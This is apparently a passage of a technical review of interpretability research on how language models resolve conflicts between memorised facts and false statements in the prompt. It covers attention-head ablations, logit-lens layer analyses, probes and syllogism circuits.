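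The Ministral-3 Instruct models did not rely more on the prompt than their base versions, although they were trained to follow instructions. This may not describe how they behave as chatbots, because Fouilhé and colleagues left out the chat formatting to keep the comparison with base models fair. The post-trained models therefore received text in a form they don't usually get from users.

### Supporting passages and irrelevant text

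Xie and colleagues' finding about coherent evidence held up better than any other. When a passage of about 120 tokens elaborated on the false statement, all 31 models gave the in-context answer more often than with the bare statement, by a median of 19 percentage points. The rate for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model rose from 39% to 97%. With the longer passage, every model gave the in-context answer at least 82% of the time except the three Ministral-3 Instruct models, which did so 71% to 76% of the time.

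The reason for the increase is less clear, since irrelevant text sometimes had the same effect. In Pythia-2.8b, placing a paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of in-context answers from 29% to 93%. When the paragraph came before the false statement instead, the share was 41%. Recency can't explain this difference, because the model gave the in-context answer more often when the statement was further from the question.

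Outside Pythia, the plant-cell paragraph had no consistent effect. It raised the share of in-context answers by 23 points in one Ministral-3 model and lowered it by 39 points in another. Fouilhé and colleagues conclude that the balance between memory and prompt is not a stable property of a model.

### The effect of the question's wording

Their strongest evidence for that conclusion comes from changing the question. After the false statement, the prompt continued in one of five ways:

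- "Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:"
- "The capital of Poland is"
- "Poland's capital is"
- "I learned that the capital of Poland is"
- "Of course, the capital of Poland is"

Fouilhé and colleagues put the effect of wording at up to 80 percentage points in their abstract and up to 95 in the body of the paper. The 80 probably comes from an appendix test of only the Pythia models, with and without the plant-cell paragraph, in which wording could change the share of in-context answers by 80 points or more. The 95 comes from another appendix test, which covered all 31 models without the paragraph. In that test, Qwen3-14B preferred the memorised capital in 0.0% of cases after the question and 95.0% after "Of course".

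The largest change was 95 points, in one model. Several others came close, including Qwen3-32B at 93 points and Pythia-12b at 89.8. The four GPT-2 models changed by only 7 to 16 points.

The plain unfinished sentence "The capital of Poland is" already brought Qwen3-14B to 71%, so "of course" is not responsible for most of the change in that model. A question straight after a statement looks like a reading exercise, in which the answer should come from the text. An unfinished sentence looks less like one, and "of course" suggests common knowledge. If the models are picking up on these cues, part of what looks like competition between memorised knowledge and the stated premise is a change in what the task appears to be. Fouilhé and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they write that they don't know which features of the wording matter.

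### The three-regime framework

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) argues that earlier results seem to disagree because researchers compared different situations. It divides these situations into three regimes, each with its own main predictor of whether the model follows the document.

| Regime | Situation | Main predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Single-source updating | The model sees one document that contradicts its memory | How coherent and assertive the document is |
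| Competitive integration | The prompt contains both the memorised answer and a contradicting document | How certain the stored fact is |
| Task-appropriate selection | The instructions say which source to use | What the instructions ask for |

On this account, Longpre and colleagues and Xie and colleagues studied the same regime with documents of different quality. Unlike Jeripity Venkata's study, the 31-model comparison varied document quality, using the same facts, and its result agrees with the framework.

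Jeripity Venkata tested the predictions about certainty on two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick, and three closed ones, GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each answered 450 factual questions after a sentence that gave a wrong answer. In the single-source condition, the prompt contained only this sentence and the question, and Claude followed the sentence 99% of the time. In the competitive condition, the model first gave its own answer, and the user then replied that a new source disagreed. Claude followed the new source 85% of the time.

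A regression related these choices to how often people view the subject's Wikipedia page:

log-odds of following the source = a + β × log(page views + 1)

In the competitive condition, each additional unit of log page views lowered the odds of following the source by 31% to 40% across all five models (β between −0.38 and −0.50). Llama 4 Maverick followed the source on 85% of the questions about the least-viewed subjects and 54% of those about the most-viewed ones. The effect was doubtful in Gemini 2.5 Flash, where it was no longer statistically significant once the analysis included answers that matched neither source.

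Page views measure how well known a subject is, and only indirectly indicate how certain a model is about one fact. Given the questions alone, the models answered between 40% (DeepSeek V3) and 62% (GPT-5.5) of them correctly, and the regression does not control for whether a model knew the answer. A model may give up its answer about an obscure film because it was guessing. The correlation with size in the 31-model study has much the same problem.

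Like the single-source condition, the capitals prompt is a false sentence followed by a question, so under the framework a country's frequency should make little difference. Four of Jeripity Venkata's five models fitted this prediction. The fifth, Llama 4 Maverick, followed the document less often for well-known subjects (72%) than for less well-known ones (95%). Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, the exceptions to Yu and colleagues' frequency effect, also fit the prediction.

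But the framework's prediction that fits these two models is wrong for most of the others, since 17 of the 31 showed a clear frequency effect. The framework also doesn't explain why post-trained Qwen3 and Ministral-3 Instruct differed on identical prompts, and it has no rule for assigning a wording to a regime in advance. "Of course" could count as an instruction to use common knowledge, but if that is decided after seeing the answers, the framework can fit almost any result.

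### Finding a fact and drawing a conclusion

Explicit instructions had the largest effect in Jeripity Venkata's experiments. On 100 of the questions, the prompt told the models either to use only the document or to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors. When told to use only the document, all five models followed the false document essentially every time. When told to use their own knowledge, GPT-5.5 followed it 6% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 8% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 12%, but Llama 4 Maverick still followed it 51% of the time and DeepSeek V3 71%.

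Tests of logical validity often include an instruction of the first kind, such as the one that told the Plymouth students to assume that the passage was true. If models respond to it the same way in these tests, memorised facts should rarely override the premises, which makes overriding a less likely explanation for their belief bias. However, models may respond differently, because reasoning from a document is harder than reporting its contents.

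In the capitals task, the in-context answer appears in the prompt, so a model can produce it by copying. Fouilhé and colleagues also tried denying the false statement, as in "The capital of Poland is not London". The smallest Pythia model preferred the city in the prompt to the real capital in 96% of cases with the original statement and 97% with the denial, so it was evidently repeating the city rather than accepting a premise. In Pythia-12b, the denial reduced this preference from 51% to 9%, so the larger model did respond to the sentence's meaning.

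Neither response requires an inference. The false sentence in the prompt supplies an answer to the question, and the task measures whether the model gives that answer or the memorised one. In a syllogism, by contrast, a model has to combine the premises to decide whether the conclusion follows, and it could repeat every premise correctly and still get this wrong.

Xie and colleagues came somewhat closer to this with true-or-false questions that take several steps to answer. Vicuna-7B's memorisation ratio rose from 1.7% on the simple factual questions to 44.9% on these, while ChatGPT's stayed about the same (3.7% and 2.6%). The passages still directly supported one answer, so a model may not have had to work through the steps itself. When Xie and colleagues split the evidence for ChatGPT's preferred answer into separate facts but left the opposing evidence in one piece, ChatGPT switched to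 the opposing answer in 38% of cases.

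## Which attention heads favour memory and which favour the context?

Because attention heads can copy words from the prompt, several groups have searched for individual heads that favour the in-context answer or the memorised one. Some of these heads have very large effects; changing a single head in Pythia-1.4b raised the share of in-context answers from 26% to 86%. But later experiments found that some apparent memory heads mainly stop the model from repeating the prompt, and that some heads favour memory with one prompt and the context with another.

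### Rescaling a single head

Yu and colleagues started with 200 prompts, half of which Pythia-1.4b had answered from memory and half from the prompt. They calculated each head's logit difference between the two capitals. The scores varied between batches of prompts, but some heads consistently favoured the same answer. The researchers then rescaled these heads one at a time:

new output of the head = α × original output

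A scaling factor α of 1 leaves the head unchanged, an α of 0 removes it, and a negative α reverses its effect. In the earlier toy model, the memory head adds (0, 3) to the logits for London and Warsaw. With an α of −0.7 it adds (0, −2.1) instead, so the total changes from (2.5, 3.5) to (2.5, −1.6), and London leads by 4.1.

The most effective memory head was 15.7 (layer 15, head 7). On the tuning prompts, a negative α turned more than 80% of the memorised answers into in-context ones. On the full set of prompts, in-context answers rose from 26% to 86.2% and memorised answers fell from 43% to 4%. (The paper gives α as −0.7 in one place and −1.5 in another.) The effect of a country's frequency also disappeared.

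These numbers don't measure how much the memorised answers depend on head 15.7, because a negative factor reverses the head's effect rather than just removing it. In the toy model, London would lead by 2 without the memory head, but it leads by 4.1 when the head's effect is reversed.

Yu and colleagues had much less success in the other direction. Strengthening the same head raised memorised answers only from 43% to 50%, and reversing a context head also had little effect. They suggest that scaling attention may not be enough because the MLP layers store the facts. The models are unlikely to lack the facts, since the tests in *Memory vs. Context?* showed that models of this size have memorised most capitals.

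Turning the head down raised the share of the model's answers that began by repeating the prompt's phrase "The capital of [country] is" from 13% to 91%. Nearly all the in-context answers after the intervention took this form. Yu and colleagues suspect that turning the head down makes the model copy more from the prompt, but they did not test this.

They also broke the head's weights down into their main directions and looked up the vocabulary words closest to each one. Many of these words were geographical, such as "Naples", "Athens" and "Ethiopia". A context head showed no such theme. When they applied the same scaling to CounterFact, a dataset of facts on many topics, memorised and in-context answers both became rarer, and the model gave other answers more often. They concluded that head 15.7 deals with one kind of knowledge and does not represent truth in general.

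### Finding heads by path patching

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, looked for whole groups of heads. They used the same kind of prompt but kept only the countries whose capitals the model knew. Their method, path patching, is a stricter form of activation patching that measures one head while holding all the others still. For the Poland prompt, it has three steps:

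1. Run the prompt and save the output of every head.
2. Replace "London" with a placeholder for an unknown word, run the prompt again and save the outputs.
3. Run the original prompt with every head fixed at its output from step 1, except for the head under test, which gets its output from step 2.

The head's context score is how much London's lead over Warsaw shrinks. In the toy model, the context head adds (2, 0) when it can copy "London" and would add (0, 0) with the placeholder. London's lead falls from −1 to −3, so the score is 2. To find memory heads, Jin and colleagues replaced the country with the placeholder and measured how much Warsaw's lead shrank.

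They then set the heads with the lowest scores to zero. Removing about 5% of the heads usually worked well, or about 60 of the 1,200 in GPT-2 XL. Across eight models, removing the heads that worked against the memorised answer raised that answer's share from 49.7% to 93.7% on average. Removing the heads that worked against the in-context answer raised the in-context answer's share from 50.3% to 88.8%. The direction Yu and colleagues found difficult was therefore no harder than the other when the researchers changed many heads together.

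A separate experiment on GPT-2 XL supports the idea of two sources. Jin and colleagues took prompts that the model answered from memory and stopped the last position from attending to particular words. The memorised capital became less likely when they blocked the country's name in the false statement, and more likely when they blocked the false capital. This suggests that the model uses "Poland" to retrieve "Warsaw" and copies "London" directly.

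A model's mechanism can change even when its answer stays the same. When the prompt contained both a true and a false statement about a country's capital, GPT-2 XL gave the true capital 97.6% of the time. But it copied the capital from the true statement and no longer retrieved it through the country's name.

Jin and colleagues call the attention heads they found universal, because heads found with capitals also worked for official languages, the countries of cities and the continents of countries. However, these are all geographical facts, so the heads may specialise in geography. The effect was also uneven. In GPT-2 XL, the share of memorised answers rose from 42% to 74% for languages but only from 37% to 51% for the countries of cities.

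### Heads that lower the false answer

A head can favour Warsaw over London by raising Warsaw's logit or by lowering London's, and the logit difference is the same in both cases. Suppose the toy model's memory head adds (−3, 0) instead of (0, 3). The total is then (−0.5, 0.5), and Warsaw still leads by 1, although the head has added nothing to Warsaw's logit.

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, found that this is roughly what happens in GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads. They took 10,000 facts from CounterFact that the model could complete correctly and put a false version in front of each:

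> Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by

GPT-2 preferred the false word in 96% of cases. With a matching set of prompts, the larger Pythia-6.9B did so in about 70%.

Ortu and colleagues first used the logit lens to see where in GPT-2 each answer appears. In the early layers, the memorised answer ("Apple") was strongest at the position of the subject, "iPhone", and the in-context answer ("Google") was strongest at its own position in the prompt. The first MLP layer roughly doubled the memorised answer's average logit at the subject's second mention, from 0.9 to 1.93. In the later layers, both answers were strongest at the last position, where the model predicts the next word. Their logits at that position grew from below 1 to about 15, and the in-context answer pulled ahead after the fifth layer. Attention contributed more to that lead than the MLPs did.

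These results agree with Jin and colleagues' account, in which attention brings a stored fact and a copied word together at the end of the prompt, but the individual heads fit it less well. Several heads in layers 9 and 10 attended to "Google" and raised its logit, as context heads should. Two others, 10.7 and 11.10, accounted for about 70% of the heads' total contribution in favour of the memorised answer. They also attended mainly to "Google", although one would expect them to attend to "iPhone" and retrieve "Apple". They lowered the logit of "Google" more than any other head in the model, and they supported "Apple" less than the average for their layers.

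These two heads help the memorised answer only by lowering its competitor, so they hardly qualify as memory heads. More attention to the false word should therefore make the model more likely to state the fact. When Ortu and colleagues multiplied the attention from the last position to this word by 5 in both heads, the share of memorised answers in GPT-2 rose from 4% to about 50%. The same change to three heads in Pythia-6.9B raised it from 30% to about 50%. Removing the two GPT-2 heads cut GPT-2's share of memorised answers from 4.13% to 0.65%.

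The prompt and the weights are still separate sources of information in this account. But the heads that most strongly favour the memorised fact seem to control how much the model copies from the prompt, and the fact itself has to come from elsewhere in the model.

This may also apply to the heads that Jin and colleagues removed to get more in-context answers. Those heads had the lowest context scores, meaning that they moved the output towards Warsaw when "London" was present. A head that suppresses copying would also get a low score. Jin and colleagues also found heads whose own output pointed to the memorised capital, so GPT-2 XL may contain both kinds.

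Head 15.7 in Pythia-1.4b is ambiguous too. We can tell from its weights that the head affects geographical words, but not whether it makes them more or less likely, because the sign of each direction is arbitrary. When Yu and colleagues reversed the head, the model began to repeat the prompt's sentence, as one would expect if the head normally suppresses copying.

### Do the heads recognise falsehoods?

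The two GPT-2 heads could still depend on memory in a subtler way. They might suppress "Google" because the model has stored that Apple made the iPhone, which would be close to the override version of the hypothesis. Or they might suppress any word the model is about to repeat, whether or not it makes the statement true.

In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared these explanations. They first reproduced most of Ortu and colleagues' results. When they strengthened randomly chosen heads in the same layers, most of the false answers remained, so the effect depends on which heads are strengthened.

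They then replaced each false statement with a true one, such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by". If the heads suppress only falsehoods, strengthening them should make little difference here. But GPT-2's accuracy fell below 90% when the researchers multiplied the attention by 5, and below 70% at a factor of 10. Pythia-6.9B's accuracy also fell below 70% at that factor, and its wrong answers were mostly words like "the" and "also". The heads were suppressing correct answers as well as false ones. McDougall and colleagues had already concluded from other experiments that head 10.7 suppresses copying in general.

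Strengthening the heads changed fewer answers when the statement was true, but this doesn't show that the heads treat true and false statements differently. The model's memory also supports a true word, so the heads can lower its score as much as they lower a false word's and still leave it as the model's answer.

Campregher and colleagues also found a flaw in the evidence that the heads restore facts. In 62% of the GPT-2 prompts, the correct answer was part of the subject's name, such as a question about who developed the "Apple A5". With the attention multiplied by 10, GPT-2 gave the correct answer to 71% of these prompts but to only 23% of the rest. In 45% of the rest, it gave neither the correct answer nor the false one. About five in six of the correct answers therefore came from prompts in which the model could have copied them from the subject's name. Pythia-6.9B depended less on such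 hints, and its share of correct answers still rose from about 30% to about 40% without them.

The form of the sentences mattered a great deal in GPT-2, even without any intervention. The researchers used three patterns:

- "iPhone was developed by Google."
- "Consider iPhone. It was developed by Google."
- "Many people know iPhone. It was developed by Google."

GPT-2 gave the memorised answer to 10 of the 10,000 prompts when both the false statement and the unfinished sentence followed the "Many people know" pattern. With the same facts, it gave the memorised answer to 2,186 when the false statement began with "Consider" and the unfinished sentence had the plain form. Repeating a pattern seems to encourage the model to copy from the false statement, so it gives the memorised answer less often.

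Replacing "Redefine" with other openings, such as "Repeat" or "This is true", changed how strongly GPT-2's main heads favoured an answer, but not which answer they favoured. The kind of answer mattered more in Pythia-6.9B, where head 24.5 favoured the in-context answer when the answer was a place and the memorised one when it was a language. The head's average effect over all the prompts was close to zero, so it would seem irrelevant from the average alone.

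### Heads that change sides

*Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* reports a similar reversal in Gemma-2b, this time with the same kind of fact. The researchers removed one head at a time and measured how the probabilities of the two capitals changed, once with a single false sentence about the capital and once with a coherent paragraph supporting the same kind of claim. The table shows the changes, in percentage points, for the four heads whose removal most helped the in-context answer in the single-sentence test.

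| Head removed | In-context answer, false sentence | Memorised answer, false sentence | In-context answer, false paragraph | Memorised answer, false paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.0 | +18 | −3 | +4 | −3 |
| 15.6 | +16 | −4 | +8 | −4 |
| 9.3 | +13 | −8 | −17 | +9 |
| 13.5 | +11 | −3 | −13 | +7 |

With a false sentence, all four heads behave like memory heads, since removing them makes the model rely more on the prompt. The paper calls them "context heads" for the same reason. With a false paragraph, heads 9.3 and 13.5 behave like context heads. The other two still behave like memory heads but have a weaker effect on the in-context answer.

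Part of the reversal may simply reflect damage to the model. Gemma-2b almost always gives the in-context answer after a false paragraph, so any damage is likely to make that answer less probable. Removing head 9.3 lowered the probability of the in-context answer by 17 points but raised that of the memorised answer by only 9, so about half of the lost probability went to other words. The same problem affects a broader result in the paper. Removing almost any component made the memorised answer less likely when there was no conflict and more likely after a false paragraph. Accuracy was already 94% in the first case and 1% in the second, so it had little room to move the other way. But damage alone can't explain why removing heads 8.0 and 15.6 made the in-context answer more probable in the paragraph test too.

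The effects of removing heads were also not additive. After a false paragraph, the memorised answer had a probability of 0.03. Removing the head with the largest effect raised this to 0.12, and removing the top three raised it to 0.24. Removing the top ten raised it only to 0.14, even though each of the ten removals raised it when done alone. A change in an early layer alters the input to later layers, so a head may behave differently once other heads are removed.

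The paper gives a mathematical example of how this can happen. It describes a transformer with two layers and one head in each, which can do two tasks. One is to recall a fact about a subject. The other is to repeat the word that came after an earlier appearance of the current word. The head in the second layer does both jobs, and in a conflict it produces the memorised answer if

exp(C₂) × C₄ > exp(C₁) × C₃

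Here C₁ is how strongly the head attends to the word it could repeat, and C₂ is how strongly it attends to the subject. C₃ is how strongly it raises the repeated word, and C₄ is how strongly it raises the memorised fact. If C₁ is 2 and the others are 1, the repeated word scores 7.4 and the fact scores 2.7, so the head favours the context. If C₄ then increases to 3, the fact scores 8.2 and the head favours memory.

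In this small model, the second-layer head can repeat a word only with help from the first-layer head. If a researcher removes the first-layer head, the second-layer head stops repeating and starts recalling the fact. Removing both heads because both looked like context heads therefore destroys the memorised answer as well. The example proves that a single head can do both jobs and that training can produce such heads in a simplified setting. Experiments like the one on Gemma-2b are needed to determine whether real models contain them.

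Other evidence counts against a fixed set of memory heads and context heads. According to *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, the heads that Jin and colleagues' method finds using prompts about capitals also work for official languages, but not for company headquarters. The paper's own figures are more mixed. In Llama 2 7B, the method restored the correct headquarters for 74% of prompts with a false sentence but only 12% of those with a false paragraph. In *CUB* (2025), a benchmark of methods that change how models use context, the researchers had to choose separately how many heads to remove for each dataset and each direction (towards memory or towards context).

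The most reliable finding is that a few heads can determine the answer when the prompt format and the kind of fact stay the same. This has held up in models from several families and in a comparison with random heads. The evidence that some heads consistently favour memory and others favour context is much weaker, so "memory head" is best read as describing what a head does with a certain kind of prompt. Most of the evidence comes from small models released between 2019 and 2024. None of these studies tested whether the same heads explain why rewording a question can change a model's answers so much.

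The copying results also weaken the link to the override version of the hypothesis. In GPT-2, the memorised answer can win because certain heads suppress a repeated word, even when the statement is true, so the model doesn't need to detect a contradiction between the premise and its memory. It is also unclear what these heads would do in a logic test, where the answer is "valid" or "invalid" and the premises contain neither word to copy.

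## At which layers is the answer settled?

When a prompt contradicts a memorised fact, the model's preference between the two answers usually becomes readable only in the second half of its layers. The same delay appears when the examples in a prompt contradict each other and when a model has memorised two conflicting facts, so it isn't specific to conflicts between memory and the prompt. There seems to be no comparable measurement for syllogisms with believable and unbelievable conclusions.

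### The layer gap

A simple way to follow the two answers through a model is to apply the logit lens after every layer and compare their probabilities:

layer gap at layer ℓ = log P(in-context answer) − log P(memorised answer)

The gap is positive when the prompt's answer is more probable than the memorised one. Both probabilities are for the first token of the answer, read at the last position of the prompt. They have the same softmax denominator, so the gap equals the difference between the two logits. In the earlier toy model, the gap starts at 0, rises to +2 after the context head and falls to −1 after the memory head.

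The next table shows a longer trajectory for the Poland prompt. The numbers are invented.

| Layer (of 32) | P(London) | P(Warsaw) | Layer gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0 |
| 16 | 0.002 | 0.001 | +0.7 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.02 | +1.6 |
| 26 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 32 | 0.20 | 0.60 | −1.1 |

At layer 16, London is twice as probable as Warsaw, but neither has more than a 0.2% chance of coming next. The gap measures the relative probability of the two answers, not whether the model is close to giving either of them.

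*Memory vs. Context?* reports average layer gaps for all 31 models on the capitals task, with 500 prompts in each of four conditions. The prompts in each condition contained either the false statement or its denial, with or without the paragraph about plant cells. In every model family, the two answers separated decisively only in the second half of the network. Ortu and colleagues had seen the in-context answer become the stronger of the two at a slightly earlier point in GPT-2 small, after the fifth of 12 layers.

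However, an average can hide earlier preferences. If the gap at some layer were +3 for half of the prompts and −3 for the other half, the average would be 0, even though the model already strongly favoured one answer or the other on every prompt. Separate averages for the prompts that the model goes on to answer from memory and those it answers from the context would rule this out.

### When later layers make the answer worse

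Later layers don't always favour memory. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) tested 11 models on 14 classification datasets. They gave each model up to 40 examples with flipped labels, so that all praise might be labelled "negative", then asked it to label a new text and scored its answer against the true label. GPT-J, which has 28 layers, was 28 percentage points less accurate with 40 flipped examples than with 40 correct ones.

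The logit lens was about equally accurate with correct and flipped examples up to a certain depth. After that, accuracy kept rising with correct examples but fell with flipped ones. Halawi and colleagues call the layers where the two accuracies diverge *critical layers*, and define them by where the gap first reaches half its final size. This happened between layers 13 and 14 in GPT-J on all but two datasets, between layers 13 and 17 of 32 in Llama 2 7B, and at layer 9 of 32 in Pythia-6.9B.

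With flipped examples, GPT-J was therefore more accurate partway through its layers than at the end, which the researchers call overthinking. They switched off parts of the model after layer 16 to see which ones reduced accuracy. The table gives GPT-J's average accuracy in percent.

| Switched off after layer 16 | Flipped labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.4 | 65.5 |
| Attention heads and MLPs | 47.7 | 64.0 |
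| Attention heads only | 47.6 | 64.5 |
| MLPs only | 38.0 | 65.8 |

Removing the late attention heads helped as much as removing the late layers altogether. The evidence from the other two models in this test is much weaker. Removing the late layers raised accuracy by 2.7 points in GPT2-XL and 0.9 points in GPT-NeoX, and each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

Halawi and colleagues traced part of the effect to what they call false induction heads. In a toy task, the flipped examples gave vegetables the label "sport". When GPT-J reached the new word "beet", these heads attended to the "sport" that followed "tomato", "garlic" and "kale", and raised its logit. The researchers found them with a score:

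score = attention to labels after examples of the same class − average attention to labels after each other class

A head that puts 0.6 of its attention on the labels after vegetables, and 0.1 on the labels after each of two other classes, scores 0.5. Removing the five highest-scoring heads from GPT-J closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap between correct and flipped examples, while removing five random heads barely helped. The researchers had picked the heads using only the toy task, so this result shows that the heads' role carried over to the 14 real datasets. When only half of the labels were wrong, removing the same heads closed 15% of the gap.

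These are context heads. The accuracy of the middle layers evidently came from the model's *semantic prior*, the meaning that a word such as "negative" has before the model sees any examples. When Halawi and colleagues replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" in one dataset, readings from the middle layers were no better than chance. Here the prior shaped the answer first, and the prompt moved the model away from it in later layers.

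### Late answers in other kinds of conflict

Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, excluded memorised answers by using tasks that models could not solve without examples, such as inferring an arithmetic operation or learning that "blimontar glemorax" means "red hat". They then changed one example to follow a different rule, such as multiplication instead of addition. Accuracy fell by an average of 16 points across four models, and the drop persisted even with seven correct examples alongside the false one. Of the answers that Qwen3-4B now got wrong, 81% followed the false example's rule.

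To find where the models represented the two rules, Jiao and colleagues trained probes, which are small classifiers that predict some property of the input from the residual stream. The probes detected both rules most clearly in the early-to-middle layers, where the logit lens gave each rule a probability close to zero. Both rules became readable through the lens only in late layers. In the latest layer the researchers show, the correct rule had a probability of 39% and the false one 22%. Without the false example, the probabilities were 53% and 0%. The probe and lens results are not quite comparable, because the researchers reworded the prompt for the lens so that the model had to name the rule instead of applying it.

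Jiao and colleagues propose that the conflict arises in one phase and the model resolves it, sometimes wrongly, in another. They identified early heads that were sensitive to a false example and late heads that lost support for the correct rule. Removing up to ten heads of either kind improved accuracy by as much as 11% in relative terms in Llama-3.2-3B, but never by more than 2% in Qwen3-4B. The probes and the lens therefore support the two-phase account better than the head removals do.

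Late layers also matter when both answers come from memory. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) trained GPT2-XL further on invented biographies of 2,000 people. Half of the people had two biographies that disagreed, for example about which university the person attended. A second copy of the model saw only one biography per person. They used the logit lens to measure the entropy of each copy's predictions at each layer. Entropy measures uncertainty and is 0 when one word has all the probability. It fell in both copies together until layer 40 of 48. After that, it kept falling towards 0 in the copy without conflicts and rose towards 1 in the other.

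Besides tracing a trajectory across layers, Pham and colleagues patched attention outputs from the conflict-free copy into the conflicted one. At the most effective layer, this changed 21% of the answers in GPT2-XL and between 59% and 67% in three other models. With real facts in place of the invented biographies, the range was 14% to 43%. The most effective layer was always in the last eighth of the network.

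But the design was biased towards late layers. Pham and colleagues had already focused on the later layers because of the lens results, and they patched only the last position. Patching an early layer at the person's name might also have changed the answer.

Answers emerge late in all these cases, so the late separation in the capitals task is weak evidence for the override version of the hypothesis. A model has to turn what it has computed into a next word by its last layer, so the choice between two words should become clear near the end whether or not memory is involved.

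### Detecting a conflict before the answer

If a memorised fact displaces a premise because the two disagree, some earlier layer should contain a signal of the disagreement. Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) looked for that signal in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*. Their main experiment used Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, and passages in which one name had replaced another. They trained one probe to detect whether a passage contradicted or supported the model's memorised answer, and a second to predict, for contradicting passages only, which answer the model would give.

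The first probe performed at chance in the earliest layers, improved from about layer 8 and reached roughly 90% accuracy at layer 13 or 14. The second was most accurate at layer 16 or 17. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model selects a source after detecting the conflict, and they found the same order in Llama 2 7B.

The order of the peaks is suggestive, but they are only two or three layers apart. A probe's best layer is where a property is easiest to read, which may not be where the model first computes it. One probe's task was also harder than the other's.

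The first probe may also have partly detected clues that a swapped name leaves in a passage. This can't be the whole explanation, because conflict detection peaked at similar layers in Llama 2 7B with fluent passages that ChatGPT wrote for Xie and colleagues.

Zhao and colleagues also found that in later layers, from about 20 to 30, the residual stream of Llama 3 8B was more skewed when the model gave the in-context answer, meaning that a few of the numbers in the vector were large and most were close to zero. The vector's length hardly differed. They did not test whether this skew affects the answer.

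The probes also do not show that the conflict signal affects the answer. The copy-suppressing heads in GPT-2 can favour the memorised answer without a conflict signal.

### What layer-by-layer readings miss

Jiao and colleagues' probes suggest that an answer can be present in the stream long before the logit lens shows it. The lens may also show the wrong answer for an early layer. Suppose an early layer of the toy model stores the two scores in reverse order, so that (1, 3) means 3 for London and 1 for Warsaw. The logit lens would then show Warsaw leading by 2.

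The **tuned lens** addresses this problem by learning a correction for each layer before the final comparison:

corrected stream = *W*ℓ × stream + *b*ℓ

Here the matrix *W*ℓ would swap the two numbers back, giving (3, 1), and *b*ℓ would be zero. Halawi and colleagues report that Belrose and colleagues, who developed the tuned lens, also found overthinking with it, so the middle layers' accuracy is not just a product of the simpler lens.

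The tuned lens has its own bias, because researchers train its corrections to match the model's final output. If London is the top answer halfway through the layers but the model outputs Warsaw, the tuned lens may already predict Warsaw at the halfway point, from information about Poland that the model hasn't used yet. Barez and colleagues warn that it can obscure intermediate steps in this way. They also describe a newer method, the Jacobian lens, which estimates how changing the stream at one layer would affect the model's outputs from that point on. It seems to work best in the middle layers, and its readings of early layers are noisy.

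Even a correct probe reading does not show that the model uses the information. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked models that process images whether a picture contained a certain object, such as a blue sphere, and required a one-word reply. Probes of the residual stream could recover almost everything they looked for, including the colours and number of background objects that the question never mentioned. Similarly, if a probe finds plausibility in the stream while a model judges validity, that would not by itself show that plausibility affects the verdict.

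Researchers can test for use by removing what the probe reads. If the probe relies on a direction *w*, they subtract the part of the stream *h* that lies along it:

new *h* = *h* − (*h* · *w* ÷ |*w*|²) × *w*

If *h* = (3, 1) and *w* = (1, 0), removing the component of *h* along *w* leaves (0, 1). If removing the conflict direction changed which answer Llama 3 gave, that would be evidence that the model uses the signal. If the answer stayed the same, that would be weaker evidence that the model doesn't use it, as with any ablation.

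Patching offers a complementary test. Researchers can take the part of the stream along *w* from a run without a conflict, insert it into a run with one, and see whether the model then answers as though the prompt agreed with its memorised knowledge. Zhao and colleagues used probes but did not try patching.

### No trajectory for belief bias

The closest work on logic is *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2024), which applies activation patching and the logit lens to syllogisms, some with true premises and some with false ones. But its models supply the last term of a conclusion, as in "Therefore, all A are...", rather than judge whether a given conclusion follows. Bertolazzi and colleagues studied validity judgements using steering vectors. Steering can show at which layers researchers can change a verdict, but the verdict may normally form at other layers.

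A direct measurement would be straightforward. Researchers could replace the two capitals in the layer gap with the two verdicts:

verdict gap at layer ℓ = log P("valid") − log P("invalid")

They could then average it separately for each of the four combinations of validity and believability. Under conflation, the curves for believable and unbelievable conclusions should separate among both valid and invalid arguments, whereas under override they should separate mainly among valid ones.

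Researchers could calculate the content effect at every layer in the same way. If it is small when the verdict first becomes readable and grows afterwards, late layers are adding the bias, much as they add errors in GPT-J when the labels are flipped. If it is already large at that point, the cause lies in earlier layers. The words "valid" and "invalid" may not yet be readable there, so researchers would need probes and patching to find it.

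## What happens inside a model that completes a syllogism?

When GPT-2 medium reads "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", some of its attention heads push it towards repeating "B" and others towards "C". In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas identified about 15 heads that together produce the valid answer. The same heads matter when real words replace the letters, but if the premises are false, these heads alone can't match the full model's performance. Kim and colleagues conclude that world knowledge interferes with the model's reasoning. Their results show that the choice of words affects how the model completes a syllogism, but the evidence for interference is weaker than it first appears.

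### The completion task

A circuit is a set of components that carries out a task inside a model. To find one for syllogisms, Kim and colleagues left out the last word of the conclusion and compared two candidates for it:

logit difference = logit of C − logit of B

A positive difference counts as a correct answer. They chose GPT-2 medium, which has 345 million parameters and 384 attention heads, because its average accuracy was more than five times that of GPT-2 small. On syllogisms of this form, it still ranked C higher in only 67% of cases. Choosing between the two letters at random would give 50%.

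The score measures whether the model combines the two premises or just repeats one of them, rather than whether its answer is valid. A model that answers "B" has repeated the first premise, "All A are B", which is a valid conclusion because it follows from the premises.

### Two ways to corrupt the prompt

Kim and colleagues located the heads mainly by activation patching. They took each component's output from a run on the original prompt, inserted it into a run on a corrupted prompt, and measured how much of the original logit difference this restored.

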